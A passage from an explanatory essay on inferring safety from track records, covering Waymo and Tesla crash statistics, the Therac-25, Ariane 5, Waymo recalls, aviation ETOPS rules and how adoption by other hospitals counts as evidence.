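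Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, had 4.06 crashes per million miles, which would mean about 203 crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75% that accounts only for chance.

The result depends heavily on how one reads the reports. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 25 were a "yes" and 39 a "maybe". Counting only the "yes" crashes gives 0.50 per million miles, 88% below the human rate. Simply dividing all 372 crashes that Waymo reported for cars with no human operator by the mileage gives about 7.4 per million, 83% above the human rate. That last comparison is unfair because it includes even minor scrapes by robotaxis but only those human crashes that reached the police.

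Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. They concluded that their count, if anything, overstated the robotaxis' crashes. That isn't obvious, because there were many more "no" cases than others, and the percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, against the 159 they counted. If Waymo's share was undercounted to the same degree, its crash rate would still be about 64% below the human rate, compared with 68% on the original count.

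### Differences between cities

The table gives crashes per million miles for Waymo (middle column, from its September 2026 release) and for human drivers (right-hand column, from the IIHS study).

| City | Crashes with injuries, to June 2026 | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 and 1.95 (71% lower) | 1.10 and 4.63 (76% lower) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 (90% lower) | 1.56 and 2.40 (35% lower) |
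| Los Angeles | 0.86 and 2.49 (65% lower) | 1.16 and 4.01 (71% lower) |
| Austin | 0.52 and 3.25 (84% lower) | 3.60 and 3.48 (4% higher) |
| Atlanta | 0.81 and 6.44 (87% lower) | no driverless service yet |
| All | 0.67 and 3.77 (82% lower) | 1.28 and 4.06 (68% lower) |

Austin is the only place where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Its rate was 4% higher, based on 2 crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. With so few crashes, the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate, and one fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate 48% lower than the human one. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with about 11 injury crashes, compared with an expected 68 for human drivers.

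San Francisco has Waymo's best result in one column and, apart from Austin, its worst in the other. This is partly because the columns count different crashes. If we count only injury crashes from the IIHS study, Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 76% lower than the human rate. The rest of the gap comes from the benchmarks. Waymo puts the human injury crash rate in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS puts it at 1.27. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its figure falls to about 4.6, which is still more than three times the IIHS figure.

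Geography probably explains most of the remaining difference. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because downtown San Francisco is harder to drive in than the suburbs across the bay, but it requires estimates of how much people drive in each small area. The IIHS approach needs fewer estimates, but it compares Waymo's cars with people who mostly drive elsewhere. It also relies on an official figure for human driving around San Francisco that jumped by more than a quarter in 2024. Teoh and colleagues suspect the jump may be an error, and it lowered the human crash rate used in the comparison.

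For all cities together, the two methods find similar reductions in injuries, even though their rates differ. The IIHS rates are 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. Both rates are less than half of those Waymo publishes.

### Who supplies the data

The IIHS study best answers critics' frequent objection that Waymo judges itself by its own benchmark, because the IIHS researchers built a separate one and did not correct for unreported crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hail services in San Francisco, and also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. Waymo publishes the federal report number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can check which crashes it included.

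The mileage is harder to check. The IIHS study took its figures for driverless miles from Waymo's own paper. Still, Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage about threefold to erase the difference IIHS found.

The crash descriptions also come from the companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the federal reports by a reasonable-person rule similar to the IIHS one. In 512 crashes the report form named a police agency, but the model classed 240 as too minor to report to the police, nearly always because the company's narrative never mentioned the police. The model also tended to adopt the company's framing. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. Human readers may do better, though they rely on the same narratives.

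Some quirks in the data bias comparisons against robotaxis. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other party's vehicle was. The automated vehicles were usually stationary when hit, so they probably weren't damaged more badly than the other vehicles. Fleet operators tow a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, and a broken sensor may be enough to prevent that. A study that treated towing as a sign of a serious crash would therefore overstate the harm in robotaxi crashes.

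In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026) complains that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. Teoh and colleagues would probably agree, since they call their own method unsustainable as fleets grow. They want operators to report mileage by month and place, and the federal database to use the same injury scale as police records.

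### Easier roads, average drivers and empty cars

Both comparisons leave out freeways, but surface streets also vary in risk. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. That suggests Waymo drove more on slow streets, where crashes tend to do less damage. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has human mileage by speed limit and hour for these cities, so the effect of either difference is unknown. Waymo's weighting by location must account for some of the difference in street speeds, since slow streets cluster in particular districts.

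The record does not cover snow or freeways. None of the five cities gets much snow, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. On 17 November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, as reported in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order does not contradict the 82% reduction, which applies only to surface streets.

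The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right group for a city that wants to know whether replacing average driving with Waymos would reduce injuries. A sober and attentive driver deciding whether to take a Waymo would want a comparison with other sober and attentive drivers, but no one records how many miles those people drive. Better evidence exists on the age of the cars, which explains little of Waymo's advantage. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymos had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

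Another bias comes from empty vehicles. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study had no one inside. Jang estimated how much this affects crash severity. People were hurt in 66% of the crashes with human drivers, 28% of the driverless ones, and 44% of the driverless ones with someone on board. Counting only occupied cars narrows the gap from about 37 percentage points to 22, so empty cars account for about 42% of it.

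Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is 82% below the human rate, the same reduction as for injuries. This is a good reply, because empty cars make Waymo's crashes look milder but can't explain why there are fewer crashes violent enough to set off an airbag.

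### Blame

Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver was taken to hospital with serious injuries. Judging by the federal report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, the Waymo could have done little differently, but the crash still meets the definition of a Waymo injury crash.

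Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving Waymo. Two involved no contact with the Waymo. Fault was harder to judge in the other four, including a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

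Counting only the crashes that were the robotaxi's fault would make the result depend on judgements based largely on the company's own accounts. It would also miss crashes that a car causes without being legally at fault, for instance by braking so abruptly that another car runs into it. If Waymos did this often, other drivers would hit them from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often per mile, although with only 13 such crashes the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymos hit the car in front 91% less often.

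Jang addressed the same question without using mileage data. In a rear-end crash between two human-driven cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so across all human drivers the two roles are equally common. Automated vehicles struck the car ahead only about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind, though they can do much less to prevent the second kind of crash.

### Injuries and deaths

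The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers do on surface streets in these cities. The difference would disappear only if Waymo's injury benchmark were more than five times too high, and a second group using its own benchmark found almost the same reduction.

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo includes them in its serious-injury category and publishes neither a separate count of fatal crashes nor a separate comparison with human drivers. It says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result. Other reports describe at least three fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists a fatal collision in San Francisco in January 2025. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it turned off the road to park. The impact threw the rider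 in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The first two fatal crashes happened in the period when Waymo drove the 271 million miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is about twice the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo had the same underlying rate, it would have had a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. This suggests that Waymo is safer, but the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

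With two fatal crashes, the method from the previous section requires enough driving that human drivers would be expected to have 6.30 fatal crashes, or about 286 million miles at the human rate used here. Waymo was 15 million miles short, about a month's driving at its late 2025 pace. But including the Dallas crash raises the requirement to about 350 million miles. The estimate of six expected crashes is also rough, because it includes deaths on fast suburban roads where Waymo may do little driving. A lower estimate would weaken the case further.

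Waymo's researchers also gathered indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating the company's software in place of one driver at a time. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the drivers who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other drivers. These results are encouraging about the kinds of mistakes that kill people today, but they don't cover deaths caused by mistakes that only software makes.

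### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla publishes much larger numbers, but for a system that a person supervises. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches and takes over when necessary. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* reports a total of 12 billion miles by July 2026. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla's safety page gives one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver.

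That is an eightfold difference, but much of it is not due to FSD. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data* reproduces Tesla's figures for the year to February 2026. Teslas that people drove themselves went 855,000 miles per major collision without active safety features, such as automatic braking, and 2.18 million with them. FSD's advantage falls from eightfold to 2.4-fold when it is compared with the second group, which has similar cars and the same safety features. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of its evidence on FSD, makes this narrower comparison and reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road.

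Even in the narrower comparison, drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and they may well prefer easy roads. Particle News' *Teslas fsd supervised fleet tops 10 billion miles hitting musks data target* (2026) reports that researchers dispute the comparison with the average driver because highways are safer per mile and the two sides count crashes differently. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published several studies of Tesla's Autopilot, has very little faith in the figures because of what he calls the company's "past deceptions", as quoted in The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*.

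Even if we accept the figures, they measure the software and the driver together, so we can't use them to work out how either would do alone. If the software made a mistake that would cause a major collision once every million miles, and drivers caught 80% of those mistakes, there would be one major collision per 5 million miles. If it made such a mistake every 100,000 miles and drivers caught 98%, the rate would be the same. Without drivers, the second system would crash ten times as often as the first. More supervised miles would make the combined rate more precise, but they wouldn't help us distinguish the two cases. For that, Tesla would have to publish how often drivers intervene and what would have happened if they hadn't.

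A mileage target for supervised driving is therefore little guide to when the supervision can stop. In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company needed about 10 billion miles of driving data for safe unsupervised driving, having earlier suggested 6 billion. Those miles may be very useful for training the software, but none of them test how it drives without supervision.

Small supervised trials provide even less evidence. The *Article 39* summary cites 793,000 miles of driving by Tesla's engineering fleet in eight European countries, with no collisions due to FSD. By the 3/n rule, this supports a claim of less than one collision per 264,000 miles. That limit is higher than the rate of major collisions Tesla reports for the average American driver.

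Tesla now has a driverless service, which was running in Dallas and Houston by April 2026, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 10 Billion Miles* (2026). Its robotaxi programme in Austin has reported 14 crashes over about 800,000 miles, according to Particle News. That is one per 57,000 miles, but this rate isn't comparable with one major collision per 5.3 million miles, because the 14 may include minor bumps. A fairer comparison is with Waymo's reports in the IIHS data when they are not sorted by severity, which came to about 7.4 per million miles against Tesla's 17.5. This comparison is still uncertain, because 14 crashes is a small sample and NHTSA changed its reporting rules in 2025. Researchers could learn more by sorting the 14 reports by severity, as IIHS did for Waymo, but Tesla redacts the narratives.

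## When a good record stops applying

A track record shows how a system performed with the software it had at the time and in the conditions it met. Anyone who uses the record to predict next year's failures assumes that the software and conditions will stay similar enough. The 3/n rule depends on this assumption because it treats the failure rate r as constant. If the assumption is false, a longer record only gives a more precise estimate of a rate that no longer applies.

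Suppose the hospital's program misses 10% of cancers on films from its older scanners and 40% on films from a new model. If 5% of the cancers appear on films from the new model, the program misses 11.5% overall. If the hospital then replaces more of its older scanners, so that half the cancers appear on films from the new model, the program misses 25%. The 11.5% figure was correct when the hospital calculated it, and the program hasn't changed since.

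### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six people massive overdoses, and some of them died, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had reused some earlier software. *Therac-25 software development and design* traces the software to the Therac-6, an earlier machine whose software dates from 1972.

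Another earlier machine, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, devices that physically stop a machine from operating in a dangerous state even if the software commands it to. Leveson explains in *Safeware* that AECL relied more on the computer for the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of these protections.

One software fault killed two patients in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The machine produced X-rays by firing a strong electron beam at a metal target, and used a much weaker beam when it treated patients with electrons directly. If an operator typed "X" by mistake and changed it to "E" within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software missed the change. The machine could then fire the strong beam with no target in the way.

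Only fast typists could trigger this fault, and operators get faster with practice, so a clean record from when they were slower may not apply later. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. By the 3/n rule, 500 treatments without an overdose rule out, with 95% confidence, only overdose rates above about one in 167.

A physicist in Chicago found the same error in the Therac-20 after hearing about the Tyler accidents. As Leveson and Turner describe, the Chicago machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week when new students were using it, and then not at all for months. The students' unusual edits to the screen triggered the error, and the interlocks shut the machine down before it could hurt anyone. The staff saw the blown fuses but didn't know that the software had been failing for years.

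The Therac-20's record therefore reflected both the software and the interlocks, much as Tesla's supervised miles reflect both the software and the driver. If the software set up a dangerous beam once in 1,000 treatments and the interlocks failed to stop one in 10,000 of those beams, there would be one overdose in 10 million treatments. Without the interlocks, the same software would cause one overdose in 1,000 treatments.

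AECL was in a poor position to notice this. According to Leveson, its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared some routines. The same manager told a meeting of users that AECL had tested the Therac-25 software for 2,700 hours, then clarified under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if nothing went wrong in that time, the 3/n rule supports only a claim of less than one failure per 900 hours. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that heavy past use makes reused software safer, because safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

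### Ariane 5

The Therac-20's clean record hid real failures. The good record of the guidance unit on the European rocket Ariane 4 was accurate, but it stopped applying when engineers put the unit on a different rocket.

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. Part of its software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers had left this part running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so they could quickly restart a countdown that stopped at the last moment. This served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it because they saw no reason to change software that had worked on Ariane 4.

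The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a format with a maximum of 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, the number stayed far below that. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the number exceeded the maximum about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited. The unit shut down. Its backup ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message from the unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

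The Ariane 4 engineers had considered this type of error and found seven numbers that might overflow. They protected four but not the other three, to save computing power, because physical limits or a large safety margin seemed to rule out a problem. They were right about Ariane 4, but a thousand more Ariane 4 flights would have made the unit look even more reliable without showing whether it would work on Ariane 5.

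A single realistic simulation of Ariane 5's flight path could have exposed the fault. The board found that engineers had left the real unit out of the full system simulations, partly because they considered it already qualified. The unit's good record was therefore part of the reason they didn't test it. The conclusion quoted in ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of inquiry board report* (1996) also cites inadequate analysis and testing of the unit as a cause. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include testing the complete system with realistic inputs and running only the software needed in flight. Furniss, writing in *Flight International*, put the cost of the new measures at up to $320 million.

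### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped for one and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation, notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about 2 million a week. People usually cite such mileage as evidence that the cars are safe, but NHTSA cited it as a reason to think that similar incidents had probably happened before.

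Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the movements of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before this release, so miles driven with earlier releases could not have revealed it.

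Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The relevant exposure here is the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, which the recall report doesn't give. Suppose the cars encountered one every 5,000 miles and illegally passed one in 100. At 2 million miles a week, they would illegally pass four buses a week. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the fleet would injure a child about once every five years. The crash record could therefore take years to reveal the fault, and even then one injury would barely change the fleet's average injury rate.

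The incidents continued after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Austin school district alone documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street.

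At least one of the later incidents seems to have had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers set a low benchmark here. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

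Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many school buses Waymo's cars encountered. NHTSA's inquiry also does not establish that the fix failed.

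### Freeways

Waymo built its published safety record on surface streets, and its cars then met different problems on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding some other hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another weakness on faster roads, where a car might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

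Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. In the autumn, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the ban took effect on 11 November and that the state cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo then filed another recall for closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

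A city that wants to know whether to allow robotaxis downtown can still use the surface-street record, but it needs separate evidence for freeways.

### What carries over to a new version

The August 2025 release shows why a strict assessor might restart the count with every update. It was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began to replace it, and at 2 million miles a week it drove roughly 15 million miles. Human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes over that distance at Waymo's benchmark rate, so one release can provide useful evidence about injuries. But at that pace it would need more than two and a half years to reach the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, and Waymo would have released many updates by then.

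Adding up the miles from every version avoids this problem, but it assumes that no update makes the system worse. *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced…* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) instead uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new system is at least as reliable.

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version fails less than once in 10 million miles, and 90% confident that the new version is at least as reliable. The assessor has a 5% chance of being wrong about the old version and a 10% chance of being wrong about the update. In the worst case, the two errors never occur together, so their probabilities add up to 15%, and the assessor can be only 85% confident that the new version fails less than once in 10 million miles.

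Now suppose the assessor needs 95% confidence in a weaker claim, that the new version fails less than once in a million miles. The odds have to rise from 85:15 to 95:5, so a clean test must be 3.35 times as probable from a version that fails once in 10 million miles as from one that fails once in a million. That takes

n = ln 3.35 / (0.000001 - 0.0000001) ≈ 1.3 million miles

Without the old record, the 3/n rule would require 3 million miles, so the old record cuts the required mileage by more than half. If the assessor were 99% confident in the update instead of 90%, about 210,000 miles would be enough.

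The assessor's confidence in the update therefore matters a great deal and needs its own evidence. The developer could show exactly what changed and rerun old tests, or count how many earlier updates made the system worse. If none of the last 50 did, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula gives a 98% chance that the next one won't. But developers can only count the harm they notice, and a release that doubled the rate of a very rare failure would probably look harmless.

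The paper also warns that a seemingly cautious way of assessing a new version can produce an estimate that is too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new version is better than the old one might start from the existing beliefs about the old version and update them as the new version passes its tests.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old version fails once in a million runs and a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000. The new version then completes 10,000 runs without a failure. A version that failed once in 1,000 runs would have a one in 22,000 chance of doing that, so the assessor dismisses the higher failure rate and expects about one failure per million runs.

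But perhaps the old version was the bad one, and the update removed most of its faults, reducing its failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The new version is then better, as the assessor believed, but its remaining faults are harder to find, so it has a 37% chance of passing the test. Allowing for this, the assessor should still give the bad case a probability of about 4% after the test, and expect about five failures per million runs.

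### When standards accept past operation

Engineering standards allow some credit for past operation, with requirements meant to exclude misleading records. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, lets a manufacturer argue that a component is "proven in use" instead of showing that it followed the standard's development procedures. The component must have a clearly limited function. The manufacturer must document how one specific configuration performed under operating conditions that were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. These conditions include the physical environment, the connections to other equipment and the way people operate the component. If anything differs, the manufacturer has to analyse the difference and usually do more testing. Periods of operation count only if people would have detected and reported any failures.

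The standard also gives guidance on how much operation is enough. At the strictest of its four safety levels, a system in continuous use must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. For 95% confidence, the 3/n rule requires 300 million hours without such a failure, which matches the standard's guidance. A manufacturer with 10,000 units running day and night would need 3.4 years. At the lowest level the requirement is 300,000 hours, which 34 units would complete in about a year. This is realistic for a simple pressure sensor that thousands of factories use, provided the factories report failures rather than just throwing broken sensors away.

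Civil aviation has a similar provision called product service history. DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, allows some credit towards certification if a developer can use past service to show equivalent safety. The developer must have run an effective system for reporting problems, analysed whether the old use resembles the new one, and controlled and recorded every change to the software, since uncontrolled changes can invalidate the history.

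An assessor applying these conditions would have had good reasons to question the records described above. The Therac-20's users did not report blown fuses as software failures, and the Therac-25 lacked the Therac-20's interlocks. Waymo changed its software in August 2025.

Ariane 5 is a harder case. Its guidance unit ran the same software as on Ariane 4, and the makers knew how it had performed there. The important difference was the flight path, which the engineers had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. An assessor who compared the unit's requirements for the two rockets might therefore have found no relevant difference. Rules about similar conditions help only when someone knows which differences matter and writes them down.

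### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

From 1953, American aviation rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. The limit ruled out the most direct routes across much of the Atlantic and nearly all of the Pacific. Jet engines later proved much more reliable than the piston engines that regulators had written the rule for.

In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow approved twin-engine aircraft to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180. The programme became known as ETOPS ("extended-range twin-engine operations"). Under the 1988 guidance, a combination of aircraft and engine normally needed about 250,000 engine hours of service worldwide. An airline needed about a year's experience with the aircraft before it could apply for 120 minutes, and about another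 year at 120 before it could apply for 180. The rate of in-flight engine shutdowns could be no higher than about 0.05 per 1,000 hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180.

These shutdown rates are high enough to measure. At 0.02 per 1,000 hours, 250,000 hours of service would include about five shutdowns. Regulators most feared the loss of both engines, which is far too rare to count in the same way, so they had to calculate its rate.

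On an eight-hour flight, two engines with this shutdown rate run for a total of 16 hours, and there is a 0.032% chance that one stops. The chance that the other stops during the next three hours is 0.006%. If the two events are independent, multiplying these chances gives about one double failure in 50 million flights. But a good record for single shutdowns does not show that the engines fail independently. Contaminated fuel could stop both engines, and so could a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. ETOPS rules therefore discourage airlines from having the same person do the same work on both engines during one visit.

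### The Boeing 777

Boeing wanted its new twin-engine jet, the 777, to have 180-minute approval from its first day in service. The aircraft would have no service record by then, so the FAA set special conditions. Boeing had to examine what had caused shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft and show how the 777's design dealt with those causes. The engine had to complete 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and a 777 had to make 1,000 test flights that imitated airline service. Boeing also had to track and correct every problem.

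The FAA gave 180-minute approval to the version with Pratt & Whitney engines on 30 May 1995, and United Airlines carried its first passengers on 7 June.

The tests alone could not have shown that the engines met the required shutdown rate. If every test and simulated flight had lasted five hours, a generous assumption, the aircraft's two engines would have run for a combined 10,000 hours and the engine on the ground for 15,000. With no shutdowns in those 25,000 hours, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.12 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, six times the limit of 0.02.

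The approval therefore also relied on experience with other aircraft. Engineers could not use that experience to calculate a shutdown rate for a new engine on a new airframe, but they could learn what had gone wrong before, look for each cause in the design, and try to provoke it in a test. A few thousand demanding cycles are too few to measure the rate of a rare failure, but they can be very good at exposing a known type of wear or leak. Substituting such tests for a measured failure rate is reasonable for a new machine that closely resembles old ones, because engineers already know most of the ways it is likely to fail. The case for doing so would be much weaker for a machine whose failures nobody had studied.

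Problems that the tests had missed still appeared in service. In 1997 British Airways temporarily took its 777s, which had General Electric engines, off transatlantic routes because bearings in the engine gearboxes were wearing out. On 17 January 2008 another British Airways 777, with Rolls-Royce engines, lost thrust in both engines on its approach to Heathrow and landed short of the runway. Everyone survived. British investigators concluded that ice had formed in the fuel system, then broken loose and blocked the flow of fuel at each engine's heat exchanger. Nobody had recognised this danger when the aircraft was certified. The 777 had been in service for more than twelve years by the time of the accident, so a longer wait before its first ocean crossing would probably not have revealed the fault either. Rolls-Royce redesigned the heat exchanger, and regulators required airlines to install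 the new one.

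## What other people's adoption can show

A hospital may have run no trial of the program, or the vendor may have changed the software since the trial, so the results no longer apply. If the hospital knows that 300 others use the program, it still has to decide how much weight to give their adoption.

### What one adoption is worth

An adoption is evidence of reliability only if adopters are more likely to choose a reliable program than an unreliable one. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely, as it did for miles driven without a death. Suppose for simplicity that a program is either reliable or unreliable, and that a careful hospital adopts a reliable one with probability 0.8 and an unreliable one with probability 0.4. One adoption then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, so it doubles the odds that the program is reliable.

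If ten careful hospitals examine the program separately and all adopt it, the ratios multiply and the odds rise by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. A sceptical buyer who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would finish at about 114 to 1, just over 99%. Although each hospital accepts four in ten unreliable programs, the chance that all ten would separately accept a given unreliable program is about one in 9,500.

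Now suppose that only the first hospital examined the program, and the other nine bought it because the first one did. The vendor's list of customers would look the same as before, but those nine would have bought the program whether or not it was reliable, so each of their adoptions has a likelihood ratio of 1. All ten adoptions together only double the odds, and the sceptical buyer's confidence rises from 10% to 18%.

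The list also leaves out the hospitals that declined the program. A careful hospital refuses a reliable program with probability 0.2 and an unreliable one with probability 0.6, so each refusal divides the odds that the program is reliable by 3, while each adoption doubles them. If ten hospitals examined the program and six bought it, the odds are multiplied by 2^6/3^4, or 0.79, and the buyer should be slightly less confident than before. To interpret the number of adopters, the buyer needs to know how many hospitals considered the program, just as interpreting a count of failures requires knowing the exposure.

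Many adopters never examine the system. Suppose only one hospital in five does, while the rest adopt with probability 0.7 for reasons unrelated to reliability. A hospital picked at random then adopts a reliable program with probability 0.72 and an unreliable one with probability 0.64. Each adoption multiplies the odds that the program is reliable by 1.125, and ten multiply them by 3.2. It would take 59 adoptions by such hospitals to provide as much evidence as adoption by the ten careful hospitals.

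That number is not hopeless, since the vendor has 300 customers. If those customers decided separately, even a little checking would add up to very strong evidence, but buyers watch each other.

### Information cascades

Even a sensible buyer can end up copying others, as the nine hospitals did. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens through an information cascade, a run of decisions in which people follow earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

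In the simplest version, hospitals decide one after another whether to adopt a system that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each gets a private signal, such as an impression from a short demonstration, which is right 70% of the time. Each also sees what the earlier hospitals chose, but not the signals behind those choices.

The first hospital has only its own signal and follows it. Suppose it adopts.

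The second hospital can work out that the first had a favourable signal. If its own signal is also favourable, it adopts. If its own signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin.

Suppose the second hospital also adopts the program. The first adoption has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The second is weaker evidence because it may have resulted from a coin toss. Once the first hospital has adopted, the second adopts with probability 0.85 if the program is good (0.7 plus half of 0.3) and 0.65 if it is bad, a ratio of 1.31. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3.05. If the third hospital's own signal is unfavourable, it divides this by 2.33, which leaves odds of 1.31 to 1 that the program is good. The third hospital therefore adopts whatever its signal was.

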